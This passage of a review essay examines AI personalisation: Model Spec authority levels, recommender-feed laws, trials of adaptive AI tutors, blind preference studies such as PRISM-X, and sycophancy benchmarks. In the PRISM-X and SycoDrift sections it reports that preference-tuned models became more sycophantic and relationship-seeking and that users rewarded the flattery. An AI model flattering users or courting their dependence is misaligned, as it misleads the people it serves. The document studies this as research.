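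Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity scores exaggerate the problem because any two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and often a length. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave only the similarity of random answers to different requests, between 0.1 and 0.2, which their paper now describes as a reference for the scale instead of a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Depending on how they identified different ideas, 20% to 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests. So the models do repeat themselves, but a high score doesn't prove that two answers contain the same idea.

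The metaphor about time became the best-known example because the answers seemed to form two groups, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 new answers from 15 models and found a river in 80.5% of them and a weaver in 13.6%. In answers from 43 of the original models, the river's share was 90.2%, so it dominated even more than the two-group description suggested. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time.

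Nobody yet knows whether people would do better. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online for a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the results.

They also found that a few extra words in the request made the answers more varied. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, and they did not test whether the answers were better. A company could add such an instruction for all users without knowing anything about them, so common defaults need not produce uniform writing. Defenders of common standards can welcome this variety, because their case doesn't require everyone to get the same metaphor.

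### What developers let users change

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules that separate what users can adjust from what they can't. OpenAI gives every instruction in its Model Spec one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

| Level | What can change it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nothing in a conversation | No detailed steps for making weapons |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that depend on the user's age |
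| Developer | The business that builds the app | A shop's assistant may not offer free shipping |
| User | An explicit instruction | Truthfulness and objectivity |
| Guideline | An explicit instruction, or hints such as the user's history | Tone and style |

The two lowest levels follow the distinction between active and passive personalisation. ChatGPT may pick up a casual tone from Ana's past chats, because tone is only a guideline, but it should depart from objectivity only if she asks. If it remembers which party she supports, it should still give her a balanced account of a tax plan, though it should generally write a one-sided argument if she requests one. OpenAI explains that an explicit request keeps the change visible to the user. It also promises that personalisation in its own consumer products will never override anything above a guideline.

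This protection is weaker in other companies' apps. A business can tell the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the person using the app may not know about the instruction. Local law can also lead a model to omit information, in which case OpenAI wants each reply to state what type of information is missing and why.

These levels come from the October 2025 version of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates and mention no change to the levels. In December 2025 the company added principles for users aged 13 to 17, under which the assistant should refuse violent or sexual role-play and encourage teenagers in danger to involve a trusted adult. In August 2026 it clarified how to handle false premises in a user's question, which is directly relevant to the standard of truth.

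OpenAI also states that it does not intend to optimise answers for revenue, or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. That would rule out the worst uses of engagement, though outsiders can't easily check the company's intentions. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and has published tests to measure how far they do.

Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement. In describing the constitution it wrote for Claude, Anthropic argues that a model which understands the reasons for good behaviour will cope better with new situations than one that follows rules mechanically. It keeps a few "hard constraints" for the most dangerous cases. One, Fortune (2026) reported, is never to give meaningful help with a biological weapons attack. Within these limits, businesses can adjust many of Claude's defaults and users can adjust some, for instance by asking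 for swearing or harsh criticism.

Judgement can adapt to unusual cases, but it is harder to predict and audit. Yuval Shany praises Claude's constitution for its openness, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*. He points out that the constitution is open even about the awkward fact that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users.

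### What lawmakers have added

Companies can rewrite their own rules. OpenAI updated its Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026. Laws change more slowly and also apply to a company's competitors.

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main factors that determine what they recommend, and any options users have for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Both articles give all users the same rights while still allowing personalised feeds. The personalised version can remain the default, so a user who never opens the settings gains little from Article 38.

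Lawmakers have also begun to act on addictive design. In 2024 the European Commission opened proceedings under the Act against TikTok and Meta, partly over features that might encourage compulsive use. That year New York and California passed laws that ban "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both states define such feeds mainly by personalisation, as feeds that select or rank posts using information about the user or their device. A list of posts from accounts the child follows can still be legal. The trade association NetChoice soon challenged the California law in court.

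This definition is easier to enforce than a ban on harmful content, but it doesn't match the problem exactly. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the harm comes from items that keep people using a feed against their better judgement, and these items can be just as gripping when everyone sees the same feed.

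## Do students learn more from adaptive systems?

Education is the easiest place to check whether personalisation works, because students who have had different lessons can still sit the same examination. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, counts 52 papers that measure the causal effects of generative AI in education, up from 20 in March. But many trials compare students who have an AI tutor with students who don't. A gain in such a trial could come from extra practice or instant feedback, so it wouldn't show that personalisation helped. To test that, researchers have to give both groups the same tutor and tailor it for only one of them.

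### The same chatbot with a different order of problems

The Taipei trial comes closest to this. Angel Chung, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and two colleagues gave every student in the five-month Python course the same video lectures, the same bank of problems and the same chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Only the order of the problems differed. Some students worked through a fixed order, from easy to hard within each of the ten modules, while for the others an algorithm chose the difficulty of each next problem. All students had to solve at least two medium, two hard and two very hard problems in each module. They took the final exam on paper, with no digital devices.

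The adaptive group's lead of 0.15 SD has a standard error of about 0.07, so the data are consistent with a true gain of about 0.02 to 0.28 SD. Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, because students in strong school systems gain 0.20 to 0.30 SD a year. That conversion is based on general schooling, so it is only a rough guide to progress in Python.

Beginners gained the most, at 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008 SD). This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so it could be due to chance. If it is real, the reason may be that a fixed order, which suits the average student, suits beginners least. The gain was also larger in less selective schools, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

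The result covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. Chung and colleagues left out 94 who dropped out or missed the examination and 29 whom the organisers flagged for cheating, all in one classroom where students had misunderstood the rules. They had registered these exclusions in advance. They also left out 154 final-year students on a faster timetable, because technical delays kept the algorithm from working until about halfway through their course. With those students included, the gain falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer significant at the 5% level. Leaving them out is reasonable given the delay, but the main result depends on it. The exclusions removed almost equal shares of the two groups, 26.7% and 26.2%, so they probably didn't favour either one.

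The two groups completed about the same number of problems. The adaptive group spent more time on them, made more attempts and asked the chatbot better questions, such as what a command does rather than what the answer is. Statistically, the extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain. But Chung and colleagues did not assign effort at random, so something else, such as growing confidence, could have raised both effort and scores.

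### How the algorithm picks a problem

The Taipei algorithm replaces the yes-or-no skill of Bayesian knowledge tracing with a quantity that changes gradually, the number of serious attempts a student would need to solve a standard problem. Call it E. In the model, E falls with every problem solved:

`new E = c2 + (E − c2) × exp(−τ × (1.2 + d))`

Here c2 is the level at which E settles, c1 is how far above c2 the student starts, τ is the student's learning speed, and d is the difficulty of the problem, from 0 (easy) to 3 (very hard). Suppose Ana starts a module at 6 attempts and will end at 2, so c2 is 2 and c1 is 4. If τ is 0.3, an easy problem lowers E to about 4.8 and a very hard one to about 3.1.

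In the formula, harder problems always teach more, so an algorithm rewarded only for lowering E would set very hard problems from the start, and many students might give up. The designers therefore reward the algorithm for matching difficulty to progress. It should set easy problems until the student has covered 40% of the distance from the starting level to the final one, then medium problems until 60%, hard ones until 80%, and very hard ones after that. A fast learner, with a τ of 0.5, is ready for medium problems after one easy problem, while a slow learner, with a τ of 0.1, needs five.

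The algorithm can't observe Ana's learning speed directly, so it uses a particle filter to estimate it. It keeps a list of possible students ("particles"), drawn from earlier students' records, and gives each a weight. After every problem, it raises the weights of those whose predicted number of attempts fits Ana's result. Suppose the list contains only the fast learner and the slow one, with equal weights and Ana's values for c1 and c2. On the first easy problem, the model predicts about 3.8 attempts for the fast learner and 5.0 for the slow one. If Ana needs three, the weight on the fast learner rises from 50% to 59%.

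For each of the four difficulty levels, the algorithm then simulates 50 possible futures of up to ten problems. It chooses the level with the highest average reward and repeats this process after every problem, using the new weights.

A language model supplies two of the signals. The first is the number of submissions in which a student changes the program's logic, rather than only correcting typos or spacing. This number explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the total number of submissions. The second is a rating of how productively the student uses the chatbot, which helps the algorithm predict at the start of a module whether the student will learn quickly.

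Simulations based on an earlier pilot suggest that adapting at all matters more than these refinements. On a scale where 1 means always choosing the right difficulty, the full algorithm scored 0.942. It scored 0.935 without the language model's contribution to predicting learning speed, and a version that looked only one problem ahead scored 0.931. The fixed order scored 0.578. But the designers' own rule defined the right difficulty, so these scores don't measure learning. The trial also tested only the full algorithm, not the versions without these refinements.

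Earlier trials of problem order gave mixed results. Chung and colleagues list five mathematics trials that compared an adaptive order with rising difficulty or another simple rule, and none found a significant gain. But four of the five had fewer than 100 students. If researchers split N students equally between two groups, the standard error of the difference is about 2/√N SD, or 0.2 SD for 100 students. A gain usually has to be about twice the standard error to be significant, so a trial of that size would probably miss a gain of 0.15 SD.

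### Tutors that students rarely used

Khanmigo, the AI tutor that Khan Academy launched in 2023 using OpenAI's GPT-4, asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, among students who were behind in mathematics and attended daily remedial sessions. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to use Khan Academy with Khanmigo in these sessions. The other grades continued their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other mathematics software at least some of the time.

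The trial therefore compared two whole programmes, both of which often adapted to the student. Khan Academy used each student's latest test scores to choose exercises at the right level, and some of the control group's software was also adaptive.

Khan Academy with Khanmigo raised scores by about 0.06 SD per school year on average, and by 0.08 SD in the second year. These averages include students who had improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Dropping them would have removed many of the students the programme had helped most. The second-year gain is 0.14 SD if only time spent in the programme is counted. The estimated first-year gain was only 0.02 SD and could easily have been chance.

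Khanmigo may have contributed little. Oreopoulos and Low estimate a gain of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice. An earlier study of Khan Academy without an AI tutor estimated an average gain of 0.0047 SD per hour, and 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that used the time best. Khan Academy alone could therefore account for the gain, but some benefit from Khanmigo can't be ruled out because the trial had no group that used Khan Academy without it.

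Students' messages from the second year suggest why. Almost all students (96%) tried Khanmigo, but the typical student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Of the messages, 39% were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, 24% were clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the chat window open automatically, but students did not send noticeably more messages.

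Use was lower still in two trials of an AI reading platform, which Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026) report in *Access is Not Enough*. All 355 children, in two American school districts, had access to the platform and were supposed to use it for at least two half-hour sessions a week. Some worked alone, while others had a human tutor who encouraged them but did not teach reading. The tutors were staff in one district and older pupils in the other.

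Among children working alone, 39% in the first district never used the platform, and average use was about two minutes a week. In the second district, 47% never used it, and the average was about five minutes. Those who used it tended to be the stronger pupils. Human tutors increased average use by one minute a week in the first district and just over four in the second, even though they spent part of each session talking with the children. Over the whole trial, this added about 22 minutes in the first district and 98 in the second, but reading scores did not improve. The trials show that encouragement can increase use, but the children used the platform too little to test whether it teaches reading well.

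Teachers' involvement may help. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona school district where teachers assigned problems on Goblins, a mathematics website whose AI tutor can talk to students through a cartoon of their own teacher. The half of the 6,000 students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students who did less. But students were not randomly assigned to use Goblins, so those who used it more may have been more motivated to begin with.

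### Doing better in practice and learning more

Even when students use a tutor, success during practice can be misleading. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a British trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools, which measured both immediate success and performance on the next topic. LearnLM is a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with further training for teaching, and Eedi is a platform for practising mathematics.

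When students in one group got the first question of a unit wrong, they received a hint written in advance for that particular mistake. Students in the other group chatted with a tutor. For each chat, the platform chose at random between a human tutor working alone and LearnLM with a human tutor supervising. The supervisors could rewrite any message before the student saw it, but they approved 76% with at most a one- or two-character change. These are the percentages of students who then answered correctly:

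| Question | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question again | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
| Any remaining question in the unit | 86.8 | 94.9 | 95.4 |
| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

Human tutors beat hints by about 26 percentage points on the repeated question, but by only 4.5 points on the next topic. LearnLM's 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next topic is promising but uncertain, since the likely range is from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. Students switched between LearnLM and human tutors from one chat to the next, so the trial can't measure the effect of months with either.

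The study also provides little evidence about the value of a long-term user profile, because LearnLM had access to the student's mistake but not to their earlier sessions. The supervisors did some of the personalising themselves. They most commonly edited messages to adjust the pace, because LearnLM often kept asking questions after a student had understood or lost patience. The results therefore apply to an AI tutor with an experienced teacher checking every message, which costs more than software alone.

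A trial in Turkey found that AI help can raise students' practice scores but lower their scores on a later test without AI. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, published in *PNAS* in 2025 by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and four colleagues, describes the trial, which involved nearly 1,000 students at a large high school. It took place in autumn 2023, in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Students first practised and then took the test. During practice, one group had only a textbook and notes. A second also had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which also used GPT-4 but gave hints instead of answers and drew on material from teachers.

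Students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the textbook group, and students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more. On the later test, students who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group (about 50 instead of 60, for example). The researchers concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its users did no better on the test than students who had practised without AI, according to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*.

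This trial tested access to two kinds of tutor, so it doesn't show whether tailoring to individuals helps. It does show that researchers can't judge a tutor by how many exercises students get right while using it. An adaptive system that relied on answers to those exercises would overestimate what the GPT Base students knew and set them harder work.

Access to a tutor can also do harm over a whole term. Barshay reports that in autumn 2025, Jing Liu randomly assigned 15 of 30 instructors at the University of Maryland to add an AI assistant to their courses. The university had developed the assistant. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* found that access lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and activity on the course website by 0.90 SD in comparisons between sections of the same course. The assistant may have replaced work that taught students more.

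That is a large loss, but Liu randomised only 30 instructors, so a few unusual classes could affect the result even though the trial included 2,379 students. Final grades also depend partly on how each instructor marks, whereas in Taipei external graders marked every examination by the same scheme.

### What students prefer and what teaches them

A popular form of personalised teaching adapts to a student's "learning style", on the theory that some people learn best from pictures and others from listening or reading. Many people do have such preferences, but do students learn more when the teaching follows them?

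In 2008 the psychologists Harold Pashler, Mark McDaniel, Doug Rohrer and Robert Bjork set out what would count as evidence for matching teaching to students' learning styles. Researchers would have to sort students by style, randomly assign some of each type to each teaching method, and give everyone the same test. The best method would then have to differ between the types. Suppose students who prefer diagrams score 75 with diagrams and 65 with text, while students who prefer text score 70 with diagrams and 60 with text. Both groups should then get diagrams, so these scores would not support matching. The psychologists found almost no studies that used this design and supported matching, and several that contradicted it.

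Beth Rogowsky, Barbara Calhoun and Paula Tallal used this kind of design in a later experiment, published in 2015. They gave adults part of a non-fiction book, either as an audiobook or as text on a screen. People who received the format they preferred did not understand more than those who received the other one, either straight afterwards or two weeks later.

Students can also misjudge how much they are learning. In a 2019 study of physics classes at Harvard, Louis Deslauriers and colleagues found that students learned more from working on problems in class than from a polished lecture on the same material, but felt that they had learned less. The effort may have made them feel less competent. A tutor that adapted to students' ratings of their own learning would have moved them towards lectures.

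What a student already knows is a better basis for tailoring. In the pilot for the Taipei course, harder problems helped students who already knew some Python more than they helped beginners, although the analysis covered only 28 people. The main trial also randomly varied the chatbot's teaching style. One version asked students to explain their reasoning, another drilled them, and a third acted as a "learning buddy". Average exam scores did not differ significantly between the versions. Individual students could still do best with different styles, but there is little reason to tailor the style until a trial shows that they do and that the best style for each student can be predicted.

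### Why published gains differ

Much of the variation in results comes from differences in the tests used. In the British results, tutoring looks far more effective if students retry the question they have just discussed than if they move to a new topic. In a smaller experiment of their own, Oreopoulos and Low found that AI help made students more likely to get the next question right, but had only a small and uncertain effect on a test a week later. They also cite a Harvard trial in which an AI tutor roughly doubled what students gained from a physics lesson, measured immediately afterwards. That gain, on a test of one lesson, isn't comparable with a gain of 0.06 SD on a test of a year's mathematics.

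Even a broad test can be biased towards the software. In the Tennessee study, Khan Academy chose exercises using students' scores on the same test that measured their progress, so students may have practised what the test covers. The researchers plan to add results from the state's own examination, which is not used to choose exercises.

Most trials are also short. Chung and colleagues cite a review of 51 studies of ChatGPT in education. About 70% of the studies that measured learning lasted eight weeks or less. Students may work harder at first because a chatbot is new. A short trial can't show whether students come to depend on the chatbot, or whether a better grasp of the basics helps them later in the course.

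The comparison group matters just as much. Several of the successful trials of adaptive problem order compared it with a random order, which is easier to beat than a sensible progression from easy to hard. Software for practising mathematics typically raises scores by 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations, according to Oreopoulos and Low, but by more where it replaces especially weak teaching. The Tennessee trial of Khanmigo was a harder test, because many control students already had good software and all had small-group sessions.

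Finally, an average includes students who hardly use the system. Researchers call this the "five-percent problem", because often only about 5% of students use educational software as much as its makers recommend. If a tutor raised scores by 0.14 SD for those students and did nothing for the rest, the average gain would be 0.007 SD, too small for almost any trial to detect. Publishing only the result for heavy users would make the tutor look much better, but would confuse its effect with the effect of those students' motivation.

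Better models may not solve this. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are well behind today's best systems, which make fewer mistakes and can hold a spoken conversation. A newer tutor might explain things better, and students who dislike typing might prefer talking to it. But the students in Tennessee mostly ignored Khanmigo before they could have found out how good its explanations were.

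## Do people prefer an assistant fitted to them?

An exam can show whether a tutor worked, but most requests to a chat assistant have no set marking criteria, so researchers usually ask people which answer they prefer. To test personalisation, they should ask the person whose information shaped the answer whether they prefer it to one from a good common model. Few studies do this. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 personalisation papers from the 2025 meeting of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and found that only two had run studies with real end users.

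### Four models, compared blind

*PRISM-X* has the right participants for this question. It builds on PRISM, a 2023 project in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described how they wanted an AI to behave and then rated answers from 21 language models. In September 2025, Hannah Rose Kirk of the University of Oxford and six colleagues recruited 530 of those people again. These participants were born in 52 countries, though nearly half lived in Britain or the United States.

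Each participant compared four models, all based on Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, mostly in its small version with 8 billion parameters:

- The generic model was Llama as Meta had released it.
- The prompted model also received a profile of the participant.
- The pooled model had further training on the choices everyone made in PRISM.
- The individual model had training on the same choices, but also learned a separate embedding for each participant, using the P-DPO method described earlier.

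Participants held four conversations, one each on a topic of their choice, their values, something controversial and their emotional wellbeing. In each, they typed an opening message, saw four replies without knowing which model wrote each one, and picked a favourite. They then chatted with all four models side by side for at least two minutes, ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100, and said the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, up to $10.

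| Model | Share of favourite first replies | Rating, compared with generic | Weekly price, compared with generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Participants clearly preferred both tuned models to the generic one, but they preferred the generic model to the prompted one. The premium they bid for the individual model was noticeable relative to the average bid of $2.96, although the bids were hypothetical. Their rankings after the full conversations imply that a participant would place the individual model above the generic one 59% of the time.

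A smaller study found a similar margin. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), 34 participants preferred a personalised reply to a non-personalised one in 62% of comparisons. But the study didn't include a pooled model in this comparison, so it can't separate the benefit of personal fit from the benefit of better training.

### What individual tuning added

In *PRISM-X*, the individual model would beat the pooled one only 51% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. It was rated about 1.5 points higher, but the standard deviation of the ratings was about 25 points, so the gain was only 0.06 SD.

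Even this 1.5-point lead depends on how errors are handled. In about 7% of conversations, a model produced an error message at some point, most often the pooled model. An error in the first reply lowered a model's score by about 56 points. The 1.5-point lead already includes a statistical correction for errors, but it shrinks to about 0.7 points if every comparison in which any model failed is dropped instead.

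Participants also rated how personalised each model seemed. The individual model scored 7.0 points above the generic model, and the pooled model scored 5.5 points above it despite having no information about the participants. The prompted model, which had such information, scored 3.9 points below the generic one. In 79% of cases, participants chose the same first reply as their favourite and as the most personalised. People seem to call a reply personal largely because they like it, so a company can't show that personalisation works by asking users whether they feel understood.

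### How far people differ

The strong showing of the pooled model could mean that people mostly like the same things, which would leave little for personalisation to add.

Another possibility is that the pooled model learned what suits each kind of question. If people mostly want warmth when they write about grief and detail when they write about tax, one model can serve both needs without information about who is writing. Or there may have been too little data on each person, since PRISM contains only about 45 ratings per participant.

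Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, provide some evidence against the last explanation. They trained a system to predict which of two replies a person would choose, and split what it learned into two parts:

`weights for one user = weights shared by everyone + that user's own adjustment`

Deleting the adjustments for individual users changed prediction accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on Community Alignment, a dataset in which the typical user studied had made 225 comparisons. Even users with at least 250 comparisons gained nothing from their adjustments. The adjustments also gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, another dataset.

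This result could mean that the method can't detect individual tastes, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested it on invented users with conflicting tastes. Personal weights predicted 91% of those users' choices, while a single shared set predicted only 52%. The method can therefore detect strong differences, but it may miss subtler ones. On the real data from Community Alignment, it predicted only about two-thirds of choices, and the remaining third could reflect individual taste as well as inconsistency. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* did find gains from individual data, so Eldagla and colleagues' result may also depend on their method and dataset.

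My reading of these figures would be too optimistic about common models if the participants were unusually alike.

Nearly 60% of participants in *PRISM-X* had a degree, and about the same share were native English speakers. The people common models serve worst may hardly appear in the data.

### What the tuned models did differently

Length explains part of the tuned models' success. Their first replies averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and 262 for the prompted one. In *PRISM-X*, each extra 100 characters was associated with 57% higher odds that a participant would choose the reply. If length itself caused this, 49 extra characters would raise the odds by about 25%. Compared with the generic model, the pooled model's odds were 31% higher and the individual model's were 46% higher. The individual model kept a significant lead over the generic one on every main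 measure after the researchers allowed for length, which is the best sign that it had learned more than to write longer replies.

People do not always want more text. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 cases from a Chinese assistant, starting from conversations in which users had given negative feedback. Wordiness was among the three most common faults, along with misunderstanding the request and leaving the task unfinished. The median reply in these cases had 738 characters, so a preference for 355 characters over 262 may not hold for much longer replies.

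Tuning also changed how the models responded. *PRISM-X* used a language model to score the conversations from 1 to 10 on several traits. The tuned models scored 0.50 higher than the others on sycophancy, 0.63 higher on relationship-seeking (acting like a friend rather than a tool), and 0.46 higher on specificity (how concrete their answers were).

With length held constant, each extra point of specificity was associated with a rating 4.9 points higher, compared with 2.3 for sycophancy and 1.1 for relationship-seeking. Multiplying these figures by how much each trait changed in the tuned models suggests that specificity added about 2.2 points to their ratings, sycophancy 1.1 and relationship-seeking 0.7. Participants therefore rewarded concrete answers most, but also flattery. These scores combine the pooled and individual models, so they reflect the effect of training on people's choices,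 whether or not the model adapts to each person.

### A small model and old choices

The prompted model's defeat is weak evidence about the memory features of today's assistants, because the researchers used simple prompts with small open models and expect prompting to work better with the strongest models. Size alone did not help in their study, where participants given a prompted model with 70 billion parameters rated it about 6 points lower than others rated the 8-billion version.

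The profiles also mainly described who people were and how they liked an AI to behave. OpenAI's example of the underwater photographer shows a different benefit of personalisation, since the right equipment to buy depends on the user's camera. A blind comparison of chats about values and feelings is a poor test of that kind of help.

The age of the data seems to matter little for participants' stated preferences. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used a language model every day rose from 5% to 32%, yet 92% agreed that their old description of how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But the choices used for training came from comparisons of much weaker models, which were told to keep replies under 50 words, so a model can't learn much from them about how someone likes a long report or a computer program. With newer data and a stronger model, the gap between individual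 and pooled tuning could be larger or smaller.

### Being asked and being observed

After the conversations, participants in *PRISM-X* rated six sources of information that an AI could use to personalise its answers. The scores below combine how useful they thought each would be, how much control it would leave them, and how comfortable they would feel with it.

| Source of information | Type | Acceptability (0–100) |
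|---|---|---|
| Written instructions from the user | Active | 76 |
| The user's ratings of answers | Active | 73 |
| Full chat history | Passive | 64 |
| Demographics | Passive | 61 |
| Psychological characteristics | Passive | 50 |
| Facial expressions or eye movements | Passive | 36 |

Participants rated chat history, which commercial memory features rely on, as nearly as useful as written instructions (about 6 points lower), but about 15 points lower for control. How acceptable people find a data source is also separate from how well models using it perform. Some of the prompted models used a summary of the participant's own written preferences, the most popular source, but still lost to models that had learned from ratings.

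The experiment gives users a practical reason to prefer being asked what they like, because an assistant that inferred their preferences from their attention would usually have been wrong about their stated favourite. Participants' ratings and bids, the two stated measures, agreed on their favourite model 72% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they wrote to first or most, agreed with the stated measures only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among four models.

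### Why simulated users mislead

Experiments with real people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user. *PRISM-X* tested this by repeating the study with GPT-4o playing each participant, based on that person's profile. GPT-4o ranked the four models after reading the participant's real conversations in one version, and after holding its own conversations in the other.

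Both versions reproduced the models' overall popularity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 or more, although the first swapped the top two. They did badly at predicting individual preferences. GPT-4o picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time when it read the real conversations and 32% when it held its own. By comparison, participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time.

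A simulation can accurately predict how many people in a group prefer each model while getting many individual preferences wrong. Suppose 60 people out of 100 prefer model A and 40 prefer model B. A program that randomly assigned 60 votes to A and 40 to B would get the totals exactly right, but on average it would predict only 52 people's choices correctly (36 who prefer A and 16 who prefer B). The totals may be good enough for choosing one model for everybody, but the individual predictions are useless for personalisation.

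Some of GPT-4o's errors also cancel out in the totals. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first-listed model best 45% of the time and the last-listed model best only 7% of the time. Because the researchers shuffled the order, no model gained overall, but many individual judgements were wrong.

The simulated users also behaved differently. They tended to discuss topics such as remote work and universal basic income, while real participants also raised abortion and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. The simulated users were more flattering, scoring 3.4 out of 10 for sycophancy compared with 1.2 for real people. In real conversations, flattery by the user and by the model reinforced each other, but in the simulations the model became less flattering after the user became more flattering. A developer testing with simulated users could therefore miss this reinforcement. The researchers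 simulated users with GPT-4o, an old model, and gave it only a written profile, so simulators trained for the purpose may do better.

### AI judges and human strangers

Researchers also use language models to judge personalised answers. Balepur and colleagues compared such judges with real users of MyScholarQA, a tool that writes research reports. The tool builds a profile from papers the user selects, suggests ways to tailor a report, and then writes it.

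In tests with synthetic users, an AI judge preferred tailored suggestions to generic ones more than 90% of the time. But in a pilot, five real users liked about 60% of the tailored suggestions and about the same share of the generic ones. All five preferred the tailored report to a generic one, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

A further 21 computer science researchers then used the tool in 90-minute interviews and were satisfied with 73% of what it produced. Their complaints revealed nine common kinds of error that the automatic tests had missed, such as profiles that exaggerated a user's expertise and suggestions that strayed from the question. Balepur and colleagues then told four language models what errors to look for, gave them examples, and asked them to predict whether a user had liked a given output. No model did significantly better than always guessing "liked",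 which would have been right two-thirds of the time.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, examined each step of personalisation using real chat histories. Models often inferred too much, for example that someone was learning French because of a single translation request. They also selected 40% to 60% of the facts about a user as relevant to a new request, while human annotators selected about 20%. Even when five models, including GPT-5.4, received only the facts the annotators considered relevant, the annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than generic ones.

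Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models, which score answers, to predict the human ratings. The models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relationship. But the three annotators were judging answers meant for strangers, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. The models' low correlation may therefore reflect the difficulty of judging on someone else's behalf as much as the weakness of the models.

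AI judges can also score well without knowing anything about the user. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of good answers, one written to meet the asker's personal criteria and one written to avoid them. The best model picked the right answer up to 76% of the time, although in the main test it was not given the asker's profile. Personal criteria probably overlap with what most people want, so a high score does not prove that a judge can tell what a particular user wants.

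### What one sitting can show

A blind comparison in one sitting is good evidence of what people like at the time, but how much it shows about benefit depends on the task. If Ana asks for a birthday message in her own style, her liking the result is most of the benefit. If she asks whether two medicines are safe together, she may prefer the friendlier answer without being able to tell that it is wrong. The physics students at Harvard misjudged their lessons in a similar way.

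A short session can also underrate personalisation, because an assistant that remembers a user's diet or job saves them more effort over a year than over an hour. First impressions may also change with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to an assistant on five consecutive days, and several of the changes in how they saw it came more from repeated use than from personalisation.

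## Does tailoring make assistants more agreeable and users more reliant?

People may have bad reasons for liking an assistant that knows them. It may agree with them when it should not, and they may depend on it too much because it seems to understand them. Suppose Ana has used an assistant with memory every evening for three months and now trusts its advice about her flatmates more than her friends' advice. The cause could be the assistant's stored profile of her, but it could also be flattery, which doesn't require knowing her, or habit, which might have formed over three months with any useful assistant.

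### Fair and unfair agreement

Counting how often an assistant agrees is a poor test of sycophancy because users are often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes SycoDrift, a test set from Meta that counts only inappropriate agreement. It contains 3,298 messages, each written to draw an assistant into agreeing with an invented user.

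The first grading step determines whether the assistant should agree with the user's claim. It classifies the claim as valid, partly valid, false, unsupported, contested, a matter of religion or values, or a personal experience that nobody else can check. The grader therefore doesn't have to treat a moral belief as a factual error. In the second step, a language model rates the assistant's reply on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if the claim needed correction and the reply didn't challenge it.

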